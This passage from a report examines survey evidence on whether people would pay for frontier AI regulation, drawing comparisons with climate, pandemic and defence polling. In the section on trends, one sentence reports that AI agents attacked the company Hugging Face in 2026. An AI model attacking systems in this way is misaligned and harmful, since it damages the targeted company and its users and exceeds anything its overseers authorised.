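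The answers do relate to behaviour. In an American sample, people who said they would give 1 percent of their income each month went on to donate 43 percent more real money to a climate charity than people who said they wouldn't. They were also more likely to avoid cars and planes and to eat less meat. The answers therefore separate more willing people from less willing ones, but they don't show that the willing ones would actually give 1 percent every month.

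People in poorer and hotter countries were more willing to contribute. On average, 78 percent of people were willing in the poorest fifth of countries, compared with 62 percent in the richest fifth. People in hot, poor countries have more to fear from warming, while people in rich countries might have to change their lives more.

Attitudes to AI show the opposite pattern. In Public First's poll, Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, and Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. A country's enthusiasm for climate action is therefore a poor guide to whether its people would pay for AI regulation. Americans' pessimism is probably good news for supporters of AI rules, because the United States has the most influence over frontier developers.

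### Do people underestimate each other?

Gallup World Poll interviewers also asked people to guess how many out of 100 others in their country would give 1 percent of their income. The average guess was 43 percent, 26 percentage points below the actual share. About four in five people guessed too low, and the average guess was too low in all 125 countries.

People who have no idea tend to guess around 50%, which is too low wherever a large majority is willing to contribute. This may explain part of the underestimate, but not all of it, because average guesses were also too low in countries where only a minority would contribute.

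Alternatively, people may have overstated their own willingness to pay while judging other people's accurately. If so, the share who would really pay might be closer to 43 percent than to 69 percent. The gap between the two figures probably reflects both undue pessimism about other people and hypothetical bias in what people say about themselves.

The pessimism matters because people are more willing to contribute when they think others will. If voters wrongly assume that hardly anyone else would pay for AI rules, support could stay lower than it otherwise would. Politicians might make the same mistake. Pollsters could check whether voters underestimate each other by adding one question. After asking people whether they would accept a charge of 10 dollars a month for AI testing, they could ask how many out of 100 compatriots would accept it.

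### Which climate policies do people accept?

People can want action on a problem without supporting a particular policy. In *Fighting Climate Change*, Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2022) surveyed about 40,000 people in 20 countries that together produce 72 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. In every country, roughly three-quarters or more called climate change an important problem and wanted their country to act. Opinions on 24 specific policies varied much more.

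Three beliefs predicted whether people supported a policy: that it would reduce emissions, that it would not hurt poorer households, and that their own household would not lose from it. Neither how worried they were about climate change nor how much they knew about it made a significant difference.

An experiment by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues supports this conclusion. They showed a random group of respondents a video about how climate change would affect their country. These people became more willing to donate money and sign a petition, but hardly changed their views on policy. Another group saw a video explaining how three policies would work and who would gain or lose: a ban on cars with combustion engines, a carbon tax with the revenue returned in cash, and investment in green infrastructure. This group's support for the policies rose.

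This seems to conflict with the American AIMS survey, in which perceived risk had by far the largest effect on support for slowing or banning AI. But the analysis of that survey left out people's beliefs about whether the policies would work, who would pay, and what their own household would lose, so it couldn't compare the effects of those beliefs with the effect of perceived risk. Worry about AI may also vary more from person to person than worry about climate change. Most people in the climate survey were already deeply concerned, so a little more concern made no difference.

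If public opinion on AI develops in the same way, warnings about catastrophe will do less and less to build support. Campaigners would have to explain why testing catches dangerous models and who pays for it. That would be harder than explaining climate policy, where it is easy to see how a wind farm replaces a coal plant.

The most popular climate policies were investments in clean technology, financed by taxes on the rich or by public debt. Carbon taxes were more popular when the revenue went to poor households. In some cases, rules such as banning polluting cars from city centres or requiring owners to insulate their buildings were more popular than a tax. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues think this is because people find it unfair that someone can pay to pollute.

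The same feeling could affect AI policy. A tax on the computing power used for training would let the richest companies pay to build dangerous models, while a licensing board could refuse them. People might therefore prefer licensing even if economists told them the tax would reduce risk more cheaply. This would need testing, because voters may see a levy on very large technology companies as fair in itself.

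Support also depends on whether people have an alternative. People who depend on their cars and have little public transport were more likely to oppose climate policies. The OECD's *International attitudes toward climate policies* found that making public transport widely available raises support for banning combustion-engine cars by about 10 percent on average. The equivalent for AI might be a guarantee that existing models stay available while new ones wait for approval, so that people lose less from a pause because they can keep using a chatbot they already like.

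These results are less reliable for poorer countries. The samples in India, Indonesia, South Africa and other middle-income countries contained too many educated city-dwellers, so Dechezleprêtre and colleagues warn that these samples reflect the online population more than each country as a whole.

### When households face the bill

France's planned rise in fuel tax is the best-known example of a climate policy that failed when drivers saw what it would cost them. In November 2018, protesters in yellow safety vests began blocking roads across the country, and the government dropped the rise within weeks.

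About three years later, most people in France still said their country should act on climate change, as did most people in 19 other countries surveyed by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues. The protests can't be used to measure how far support for the tax fell, since protesters are not a representative sample and many had other grievances. But they do show that a government can have majority support for its goal and still be unable to charge people for it. The number of people who oppose a policy strongly enough to block a road may matter more than the number who support its goal in a poll.

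Governments can offset the cost of a tax by returning the revenue to households, as Canada and Switzerland did with their carbon taxes. Mildenberger and colleagues (2022), as described by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, found that people in both countries underestimated how much they received. Telling them the true amount had very little effect on support for the tax in Switzerland and reduced it in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. Mildenberger and colleagues concluded that party loyalty largely determined what people thought of the tax.

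This is hard to reconcile with the experiment in 20 countries, where explanations did raise support. The results probably differ because most of those respondents were considering a policy that parties had not yet fought over, while Canadians already knew which side they were on. This implies that a government should explain an AI charge, and any compensation, before the parties take sides on it. The US government may have little time to do so, since the parties already differ on competing with China.

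People can also accept losses for their country that they might resist in their own budget, since a national loss can feel less personal than the price of petrol. Clean Energy Wire's *Large global majority wants ambitious world wide carbon pricing* reports that three-quarters of people in the European Union and over half in the United States backed a global carbon scheme that would cost their country money.

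### Pandemic preparedness and the defence budget

PAX sapiens and Pandemic Action Network's *National Poll on American Attitudes Toward U.S. Government Investments in Pandemic Preparedness* (2023) shows that support depends heavily on how a researcher asks about money. Both organisations campaign for more spending on preparedness. YouGov surveyed 2,000 Americans for the poll in January 2023.

Sixty-six percent supported federal investment in pandemic preparedness when no amount was specified. After reading what COVID-19 had cost and what prevention would cost, 50 percent supported raising federal spending by as much as the Biden administration had requested, and 26 percent neither supported nor opposed it. Support was 16 points lower with the costs included, close to the 17-point gap Gallup found between support for AI rules with no stated cost and support for rules that slow development.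 The similarity may be a coincidence, since the costs in the two surveys were very different.

Respondents also wrote down how much they would personally contribute each year to a "reliable and effective" system for stopping outbreaks. The median was $25 and the mean was $580. PAX sapiens and Pandemic Action Network multiply both by 144 million taxpayers and conclude that Americans would give between $3.6 billion and $83.5 billion a year, but they mention only the higher figure in their summary.

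The higher figure depends on a few extraordinary answers. The analysts dropped 183 people, mostly because they offered more than their income or didn't report one, which left about 1,817. One of the remaining answers was 240,000 dollars. That answer alone adds

240,000 ÷ 1,817 ≈ 132 dollars

to the mean, almost a quarter of the total. Meanwhile, 654 people, or about 36 percent, would contribute nothing.

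The median, 25 dollars a year or about 2 dollars a month, is a better guide to what a majority would accept if everyone had to pay the same. Atozou and colleagues found a median exaggeration factor of 1.39 for public goods, and dividing by it gives 18 dollars a year. This figure is uncertain because the median was 50 dollars before the analysts excluded any respondents. The question also asked about a voluntary gift, and people might have accepted a higher amount if it had asked about a tax that everyone had to pay.

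Support was strongly partisan. With education and experience of COVID-19 held constant, the published coefficients imply that the odds of a Democrat supporting federal funding were

e^(1.34 + 0.37) ≈ 5.5

times those of a Republican. A rough equivalent for Gallup's question about keeping AI rules even if development slows, where 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans chose the rules, is a ratio of only about 2. Americans had argued about masks and lockdowns for almost three years by January 2023, so this could be a preview of what happens to a safety policy after it starts to restrict people's lives.

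PAX sapiens and Pandemic Action Network say that personal experience of loss drives support for preparedness, but their own analysis is more mixed. People were more supportive if they knew someone who became seriously ill or if their own mental health had suffered. But people who had been ill themselves had only about half the odds of supporting federal funding, and people who had suffered economic stress were also less supportive. An AI disaster would therefore not necessarily make its victims support expensive prevention.

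The poll's defence question combined two claims, that pandemic preparedness is a matter of national security and that some existing defence money should pay for it. People who agreed with the first but wanted to protect the defence budget had no answer that fitted. Fifty-six percent agreed with the combined statement, slightly more than the 50 percent who wanted extra federal spending. PAX sapiens and Pandemic Action Network nevertheless report the 50 percent as a preference for new money over reallocating existing budgets.

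Describing AI rules as national security doesn't guarantee extra support, since national-security testing was the least popular form of oversight in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Supporters of the rules might want to fund them from the defence budget because households wouldn't get a bill and tests for bioweapons risks are easy to present as defence.

Support for defence is also a misleading guide to support for AI regulation, because fear of a rival is a reason to spend more on defence but can turn people against AI rules. A voter willing to pay higher taxes for missiles may therefore oppose a pause in AI development that would cost them much less.

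### Can these figures be ranked?

It is tempting to line up the results and see which good people value most.

| Good | Countries | Cost named | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate action | 125 countries | 1% of household income every month | 69% |
| Global carbon pricing | European Union, United States | The respondent's country loses money | About 75% and over 50% |
| Plans for catastrophic risks | New Zealand | None | 66% |
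| Pandemic preparedness | United States | None | 66% |
| Pandemic preparedness | United States | More federal spending | 50% |
| Pandemic preparedness | United States | Money from the existing defence budget | 56% |
| Pandemic preparedness | United States | 25 dollars a year, given voluntarily | About 50% |
| Rules on AI safety and data security | United States | Slower AI development | 80% |
| Pause in AI development | Canada, France, Germany, Spain, United Kingdom, United States | Lost benefits | 45–51% |
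| More careful AI development | Canada, United Kingdom | Possibly falling behind other countries | 53% in each |

The table is a poor basis for ranking these goods, because AI safety has both the highest and the lowest support in it. American support for pandemic preparedness varies by 16 points depending on the cost. The differences between rows could easily come from the questions, the countries or the year.

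The amounts of money are just as hard to compare. For a household with an income of 60,000 dollars, the climate question implies 600 dollars a year, which is 24 times the median contribution to pandemic preparedness. This surely doesn't mean that people care 24 times as much about the climate. In the climate survey, people said yes or no to a figure the researchers had chosen, and seeing that figure may have made it seem reasonable. In the pandemic survey, people had to come up with their own figure, and many people who are asked to do that write zero or a round number.

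A fair comparison would attach the same household cost to each policy. Researchers could randomly assign people to vote on AI testing, pandemic preparedness, emissions cuts or defence, each funded by a compulsory charge of 10 dollars a month per household. With 1,000 people in each group, they would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in support of about 6 percentage points between any two policies.

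### What is different about AI

Even a fair comparison would leave out some differences that would matter after a law passed. Climate policies often impose costs that ordinary people notice at once, such as the price of petrol or a new heating system. World Commerce Review's *Mitigating climate policy costs* points out that the losses may be immediate, visible and concentrated, while the benefits may be diffuse and delayed.

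The costs of testing or licensing frontier AI fall first on a few developers. Households pay later, through higher subscription prices or slower growth, and probably won't connect these with the law. People also don't miss a model they have never used. AI rules should therefore provoke less public anger at first than a fuel tax, unless they take away a tool people already rely on.

Developers, however, will notice the costs immediately, and a few large companies can organise far more easily than the millions of drivers who would pay a climate tax. These companies can also afford to tell the public what regulation costs, and Gallego and Kuo's experiment suggests that such a campaign could work. Voters may therefore turn against an AI law because companies persuade them it has a cost, rather than because they feel the cost themselves, as they do with a climate tax.

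The benefits of AI regulation are also harder to see. People can't see a prevented pandemic either, but they know what a pandemic is like, and 37 percent of the Americans in the preparedness poll knew someone who had died of COVID-19. A regulator that prevented an AI catastrophe could not cite an earlier one to show what people had been spared. If belief in a policy's effectiveness matters as much for AI as it does for the climate, publishing the dangerous faults that testers find could raise public support more than further warnings about extinction.

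Nobody can say with authority how likely an AI catastrophe is. Scientists can estimate how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause, and historians can count past pandemics, but estimates of AI risk rest only on judgement. Noetel and colleagues cite three large surveys in which most AI researchers gave at least a 5 percent chance that superhuman AI would be "extremely bad", but they note that the idea of AI causing human extinction is heavily contested. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1 percent, but the median was around 15 percent.

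Suppose a rule would remove a tenth of the risk. Someone who puts the danger at 1 percent gains a 0.1-point reduction in the chance of dying, and someone who puts it at 15 percent gains 1.5 points. At the 10 million dollars that American policymakers place on a life, these reductions are worth

0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 dollars and 0.015 × 10,000,000 = 150,000 dollars.

Both sums are far larger than anything people offer in surveys, so voters evidently don't make this calculation. They may not believe the percentages they give, or may doubt that any rule would reduce the risk by a tenth. But a debate about the price of AI safety can quickly turn into one about the size of the danger, because two voters who value their lives equally and agree on what the rule would do can still differ by a factor of 15 on what it is worth. There is no official estimate that could settle the argument.

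## Would people still pay if other countries did not regulate?

Two voters who agree about the danger of AI can still disagree about a national rule because they expect different things from other countries. Suppose an American law stops a company from releasing a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and a Chinese company releases a similar model six months later. Americans would have paid for six months of extra safety. We first consider when such a rule serves a country's interests, and then what people say about it.

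### When does it pay to act alone?

Let B be the benefit to the whole world if every country regulated, and s the share of that benefit that goes to one country. If only that country regulates, the world gets a fraction e of the benefit. The country gains from unilateral regulation if its part of the benefit is larger than its cost, C:

e × s × B > C.

In an invented example, the total benefit (B) is $1,000 billion, the country's share of it (s) is 0.25 and the country's cost (C) is $100 billion. If the country could achieve the whole benefit alone (e = 1), it would receive $250 billion, for a net gain of $150 billion. If it could achieve only 30 percent (e = 0.3), it would receive $75 billion, for a net loss of $25 billion. It breaks even at e = 0.4 (100 ÷ 250).

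Even at e = 0.3, the rule is worth 300 billion to the world, three times its cost. A voter who counts everyone equally should therefore support it, although one who cares only about compatriots should reject it. With these numbers, the two would disagree whenever e is between 0.1 and 0.4.

The United States and China probably have the highest values of e, because most frontier developers are in one or the other. Their inspectors can visit the laboratories, and their courts can stop a training run. But neither country can control the other's developers, so neither has an e of 1.

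Other countries' responses can also cancel some of the benefit. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, explain how this happens with carbon. When some countries burn less fossil fuel, its price falls and other countries burn more, and energy-intensive production may move abroad. Strict AI rules could similarly drive researchers, investors and customers to countries with looser ones. In the worst case e is negative, because the rule slows careful developers and lets a careless one take the lead.

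A country without a frontier developer may get almost no protection from catastrophes by regulating alone, because keeping a dangerous model off its own market wouldn't stop someone abroad from using it to start a pandemic. It also has less to lose from regulating, since it has no leading AI company to hold back. A market as large as the European Union might get more protection if developers would rather follow its rules everywhere than build a separate version for Europeans.

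Whether a country should wait for others depends on the kind of danger. In an example with four identical countries, each gets a quarter of the 1,000 billion benefit of removing the danger and pays 100 billion to regulate. If each country's rule removes a quarter of the danger whatever the others do, a country gains 62.5 billion (0.25 × 250 billion) from its own rule, which is less than the 100 billion it pays. Every government would therefore rather free ride, although each country would be 150 billion better off if all four regulated than if none did.

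Suppose instead that one unregulated country is enough to cause most catastrophes, so that rules in three countries achieve only 30 percent of the benefit. The fourth country raises the benefit to 100 percent by joining, and gains 175 billion (0.7 × 250). It should regulate if the other three do, and not otherwise. Conditional cooperation therefore makes sense even for a voter who doesn't care about fairness.

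Frontier AI probably involves both kinds of danger. Each laboratory adds to the risk of an accident, but a terrorist needs only one capable model with weak safeguards.

### An argument for spending without waiting

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify a lot of US spending on preventing catastrophes, even if the government counts only the benefits to its own citizens and no other country helps. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put an American's risk of dying in one of these in the next decade at about 1 percent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

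They propose a set of measures that would cost less than 400 billion dollars over ten years, and assume that these would lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Because a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points, which saves

0.00055 × 330,000,000 = 181,500 American lives

on average. At 7 million dollars per life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, this comes to 1.27 trillion dollars. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the country pays the whole cost at once and gets the benefit only after ten years, and discount the benefit by 7 percent a year:

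1,270 ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ 646 billion dollars.

The measures therefore pass the cost-benefit test. About 80 percent of the benefit, or 517 billion dollars, goes to Americans alive today, so the argument holds even if voters don't care about future generations. The benefit is more than 20 times the cost with the Department's main figure of 11.8 million dollars per life, a 3 percent discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

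The weakest step in the argument is the size of the risk reduction. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining all the ways the world might be, given what we know, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That seems modest, at about a twentieth of the 1.85 percent risk per decade that they derive from Ord, but nobody can check it, and they admit that the estimates for AI are the most speculative. On their most cautious values, the measures are worthwhile only if they reduce the risk by at least 0.062 percentage points (0.1 × 400 ÷ 646). On their central values for life and discounting, 0.025 points would be enough.

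Whether the benefit exceeds the cost also depends on the value placed on a life. American health researchers often judge treatments against a threshold of $50,000 per year of healthy life. Shulman and Thornley consider this figure outdated and calculate that at $100,000 the benefit would be $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, the benefit would be about half the cost, although they believe many of the individual measures would still pass a cost-benefit test.

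The more serious objection to applying their calculation to AI regulation is that it is mostly about pandemics. Of the roughly 320 billion dollars they list, about 300 billion goes to protection against biological threats and at most 10 billion to AI safety and governance. The AI money would pay for research, and they don't count any loss from slower AI development. A pause could easily cost more than their entire AI budget. They themselves warn that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people of consumer goods and cures.

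The calculation also depends on the paying country's population. The same 0.1-point reduction would be worth only about 20 billion dollars to the citizens of a country of 10 million people, even if each life were valued as highly as in the United States. Cooperation makes larger projects worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs 1 trillion dollars and lowers the risk by 0.1 points. On their cautious values, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worth the money for a coalition that shared the cost.

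They expect voters to accept policies that pass this test, because the test is based on what citizens will pay for their own safety. But researchers infer that amount largely from private choices, such as buying a bike helmet or demanding higher wages for dangerous work, where the person who pays gets the whole benefit. Over ten years, the 400 billion dollars comes to about 120 dollars a year for each American, including children, while the median American in the 2023 pandemic preparedness poll offered 25 dollars.

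### What would humanity pay?

Economists can avoid the problem of other countries by imagining a planner who decides for everyone, which makes both s and e equal to 1 in the model. Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask in *The Economics of p(doom)* how much such a planner would give up to ensure the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The planner would give up 87.5 percent of humanity's consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, and at least 10 percent to avoid a 1 percent immediate risk and a further 1 percent risk 50 years later.

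The first result assumes that safe AI would make the economy grow by 30 percent a year and that the planner discounts future welfare by 3 percent a year. Their published figures imply that the share of consumption left over is

exp(−0.1 × (10.76 + 30 ÷ 3)) ≈ 0.125,

where 0.1 is the risk and 10.76 is the logarithm of today's consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence. If growth were only 5 percent, the planner would pay 71 percent. The 10.76 implies that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive, which seems far too much. With a multiple of 50, the answer would be about 75 percent at the original growth rate.

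The extinction risk the planner would accept depends much more on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption stops adding to welfare. In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, where risk aversion is 1.5, the planner would build transformative AI only if the risk of immediate extinction were below 0.28 percent. That limit rises to 45 percent if risk aversion is 1 and falls to about 0.001 percent if it is 2. Growiec and Prettner point out that most published estimates of people's risk aversion are above 1. But those estimates describe individuals, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that humanity's attitude to extinction may be different.

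No government acts for all of humanity, so the planner's answer is the most that countries could reasonably spend together, not a prediction of what any country would spend alone. Growiec and Prettner note that the actual decision may be made by a few political leaders and company heads who are unusually willing to take risks or feel forced to by competition.

### What people say about acting alone on climate change

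Most people say they support fighting climate change whatever other countries do. Tingley and Tomz analysed a 2009 survey in the United States and 12 European countries that asked whether to do as much as possible even if others do less, or only as much as others do. On average, 79 percent chose the first option, ranging from 61 percent in Turkey to 92 percent in Portugal. The Europeans were asked about "European countries" as a group, so only the American figure, 76 percent, is about one country acting alone.

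Tingley and Tomz also used a World Bank poll from 16 countries, including Bangladesh, China, Kenya and the United States. Respondents said whether their country should limit emissions if other countries reached an agreement at the coming Copenhagen summit, and whether it had a responsibility to take steps if they didn't. Eighty-six percent wanted action in both cases, 8 percent only with an agreement, and 3 percent only without one. A failed summit would have reduced support from 94 to 89 percent overall, from 85 to 76 percent in the United States, and from 86 to 69 percent in Russia.

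The real drops may be larger than these. It is hard to deny having a "responsibility", and "taking steps" is a weaker commitment than limiting emissions. The poll also didn't mention a price, but Tingley and Tomz found that people who expected higher energy prices were at least as likely to want action in both cases as people who didn't.

In their own survey, they asked 708 Americans what the United States should do in each of five situations, ranging from a large increase in most other countries' use of fossil fuels to a large decrease. They scored the answers from −100, for a large American increase, to 100, for a large American cut. The average was 53 when other countries changed nothing and about the same when they used more fossil fuel. It rose to 64 when they made small cuts and above 70 when they made large ones. The table shows how individuals' answers changed between situations.

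| Change in other countries' fossil fuel use | More in favour of American cuts | Less in favour | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no change to a small decrease | 22% | 3% | 75% |
| From a small to a large decrease | 18% | 5% | 77% |
| From no change to a small increase | 9% | 7% | 83% |
| From a small to a large increase | 10% | 8% | 83% |

Over the five situations, 55 percent never changed their answer, 23 percent consistently followed other countries, and 5 percent consistently did the opposite, often to make up for other countries' pollution. The rest fitted no simple pattern. About a fifth of those who never changed their answer were unwilling to make sacrifices and always wanted the United States to keep its fuel use the same.

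The sample came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The averages followed the same pattern in both parties, so the imbalance probably doesn't explain that pattern. But everyone answered all five questions in one sitting, and some people may have repeated their answer to seem consistent.

### Does it help when others join?

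Experiments that describe a specific policy usually find that people support it more when other countries act too. In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, Bechtel and Scheve (2013) showed people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States hypothetical climate agreements. People were more supportive when an agreement cost less and when more countries took part.

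A domestic carbon tax is closer to national AI regulation. For *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout asked 2,000 people in each of France, Germany and the United Kingdom in April 2019 about such a tax, which their country would adopt either alone or with others. People were more willing to bear the costs if other countries contributed too, according to ECONtribute, the German research cluster to which Bechtel belongs.

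For *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed about 3,000 people in China and as many in the United States. Respondents cared about other countries' contributions when they judged the design of a climate agreement. But after giving random groups different information about how other countries were behaving, the researchers concluded that broken promises abroad were unlikely to undermine support at home. Their later paper, *Domestic provision of global public goods* (2022), also used experiments in both countries and found that other countries' behaviour matters only in some circumstances.

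Much of this disagreement disappears if support rises when other countries cooperate but doesn't fall when they fail to, as in Tingley and Tomz's survey. The carbon tax experiment tested the effect of other countries joining, and the Paris experiment tested the effect of other countries failing to cooperate. A government could then make a policy more popular by waiting for partners, but going ahead without them wouldn't necessarily reduce its existing support.

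Scimex's *Seeing other countries making an effort on climate policy makes people more* describes a survey of 4,000 people in China, India, Japan and the United States. Those who believed that other countries were making an effort were more supportive of climate policies at home. This is only a correlation, and people who care about the climate may like to think that others do too. People may also underestimate other countries' efforts, since people in all 125 countries of the Gallup World Poll underestimated even their compatriots' willingness to pay.

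### Cost and company

Higher costs don't seem to make people more insistent that other countries join. When Tingley and Tomz reanalysed Bechtel and Scheve's data, people preferred broad agreements to narrow ones by about the same margin at every household cost. They found the same in an older American study where costs ranged from $6 to $2,400 a year. If this is also true of AI, a government that regulates alone would lose about as many supporters whether the rule is cheap or expensive.

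The cost itself can matter a great deal, however. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* reports a conjoint experiment from April 2021 in which 1,751 Americans chose between agreements to vaccinate the world against COVID-19. Cost affected their choices more than any other feature of the agreements. People were 7 percentage points less likely to choose an agreement that cost each household $5 than one that cost $1, and 18 points less likely to choose one that cost $20.

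Support fell by nearly 2 points per dollar up to 5 dollars and by less than 1 point per dollar after that. Even at 20 dollars each, American households would have raised about 2.4 billion of the 50 billion dollars needed. But people in a conjoint experiment can always pick the cheaper package, so these drops in support don't show how many would vote against a 20-dollar charge if there were no cheaper offer.

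### How many countries should join an AI agreement?

The closest experiment on AI is about international agreements. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, surveyed 45,135 adults in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between June and August 2024. Respondents compared pairs of proposed agreements that 40, 80, 120 or 160 of the world's 195 countries would join. The proposals also varied in who led the drafting, which risks the agreement covered, and whether enforcement was global, multilateral, domestic or absent.

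People most wanted broad participation. They also preferred the United Nations as leader over the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together, and they strongly supported some forms of enforcement. This fits Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that most of the publics they surveyed prefer international AI rules to national ones. No single feature seems to have had an overwhelming effect, since the marginal means are all fairly close to 50 percent, ranging from roughly 40 to 55.

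People may have preferred agreements with more countries because they thought these would work better, share the burden more widely, or be more legitimate. Gallego and colleagues expected the number of countries to matter partly because broad agreements are more effective. But for frontier AI, the number of countries is a poor guide to effectiveness, because an agreement among 160 countries without the United States and China would leave most frontier developers unregulated, while one between those two would cover nearly all of them.

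The respondents also weren't judging proposals specifically about frontier AI. They were most drawn to agreements that protect personal data, although they most often mentioned autonomous weapons and job losses when Gallego and colleagues asked about their worries directly. A country can protect its citizens' data fairly well on its own, so people must want many partners partly for reasons other than the limits of what one country could achieve.

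Even the smallest agreement had 40 members, so the experiment doesn't show what people think of one country regulating alone. It also didn't mention a cost, and Gallego and Kuo tested their arguments about costs in a separate study. No published experiment seems to have measured support for a costly AI rule while varying whether the United States or China adopts it too. The closest thing to direct evidence is the POLITICO poll, in which 53 percent of Canadians and Britons said they would put safety first even if their country might fall behind.

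### Why going alone may be less popular for AI

Support for acting alone is probably lower for AI than for climate change. If Germany cuts its emissions, the world emits less than it otherwise would, even if China emits more and some of Germany's emissions move abroad. But if Germany stopped a dangerous AI model and a Chinese company released the same one, Germans might be no safer. People may also worry that regulating AI alone would let another country become the most powerful. Climate policy can drive some factories abroad, but few people think it has that effect.

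Support for AI regulation may therefore fall by more than the 9 points seen among Americans in the World Bank poll. A 9-point drop would still leave Gallup's 80 percent majority for keeping AI rules well above half. In the POLITICO poll, where supporters of a pause lead narrowly, the same drop would leave them outnumbered in several countries, because each point that moved from support to opposition would cut the lead by two points.

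People who will support regulation only if other countries regulate too should, in one respect, be easier to reassure about AI than about climate change. Dozens of countries emit a lot of carbon, but on AI an American may need to hear only that China is regulating. She would also need to believe that China was complying, which is harder to verify for a training run than for a coal plant. The preference for enforcement in Gallego and colleagues' experiment suggests that people would want some proof of compliance.

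### Pressure on countries that stay out

People who oppose relaxing their own country's rules when other countries pollute may still want to punish the polluters. Tingley and Tomz found that many were willing to impose economic sanctions on polluting countries or shame them in international forums, especially if those countries were breaking a treaty. They think such penalties are a better basis for cooperation than threatening to pollute in return, which few citizens support.

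The equivalent for AI would be to bar models that haven't passed a safety test or to stop selling advanced chips to countries that refuse to regulate. Such measures would raise e by giving foreign developers a reason to follow the rules. They would also raise C, since people would lose access to some foreign models and domestic chip companies would lose customers. Citizens might support them more readily than a rule that applies only to their own companies.

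A government can also try to influence opinion in other countries by regulating first. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments in ten major carbon-emitting countries. Unconditional promises to act increased support for ambitious climate policy abroad, but promises to act only if others did too had no such effect. An American promise to regulate frontier AI as soon as China does might therefore persuade few people in China, and a law already in force might persuade more. But the effect on Chinese policy would depend on how far the Chinese government follows public opinion, and the United States would bear the cost of its law in the meantime.

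## Does stated support last and reach the law?

A costly law on frontier AI would take years to pass and enforce, so majority support in one poll matters only if it lasts. To check that, pollsters have to repeat a question word for word, because new wording can change answers more than a real shift in opinion does.

### Has support changed over time?

Surveys have used the statement that AI "is a technology that requires careful management" for a fairly long time. For *Preliminary Survey Results*, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues put it to 13,350 people in the United States and ten European countries in early 2023 and compared the answers with those from older surveys.

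| Place | Year | Agree | Totally agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2018 | 83% | 52% |
| United States | 2023 | 91% | 71% |
| Europe | 2017 | 88% | 53% |
| Europe | 2023 | 92% | 68% |

People tend to agree with a statement this mild, but that was true in every year, so agreement bias can't explain the rise. In the United States, the share of people who didn't know fell by 6 points, so most of the 8-point gain probably came from people who previously had no opinion, not from opponents who changed their minds. The growth in total agreement is more impressive. The European comparison is rougher because the 2017 question was about AI and robots together.

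Those figures predate most of the events that made frontier AI a political issue. The best comparison for 2026 comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. Between those months, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development.

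These events may still have changed people's views on regulation. A break-in at a software company hardly affects anyone's daily life, so people could become more afraid of a catastrophe without changing their answer to this question. In the same poll, 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but we can't tell from one poll whether that share had risen.

Some other measures did rise. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain after a week of public warnings. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) describes a poll in which Americans had become more concerned about AI's environmental effects over the past year. Neither result is about regulation, and the increase in Britain could fade once the warnings stop.

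Two-thirds of American voters said AI would harm society more than help it in an NBC exit poll from the November elections, cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). This does not establish a rise from Quinnipiac's 53 percent, because NBC interviewed only voters and asked about society rather than daily life.

None of these repeated questions mentions a cost of regulation. The closest evidence of a trend comes from two differently worded questions. In September 2026, 86 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. In Gallup's earlier survey, 80 percent chose rules over speed, and 9 percent chose speed. The comparison is loose, but it shows no sign of growing opposition to rules.

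Quinnipiac also gave people four options for the pace of development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. In the POLITICO poll, where people had to choose between pausing and continuing, at least 45 percent chose the pause in every country. Apparently, some people who choose a pause over continuing would settle for a slowdown.

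### Will people sign a petition?

Giving a pollster an opinion takes almost no effort, and signing a public petition takes only a little more. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested how many people would sign one. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, and registered their plans in advance. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed.

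Respondents knew little about the technology, although they could earn 50 cents for a correct answer. Only about 12 percent could estimate the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country to within five. Given three descriptions of how systems like ChatGPT work, 24 percent correctly chose prediction, compared with the roughly 33 percent expected from random guessing. Many people must therefore have held mistaken beliefs, for example that these systems follow fixed rules or replicate the human brain.

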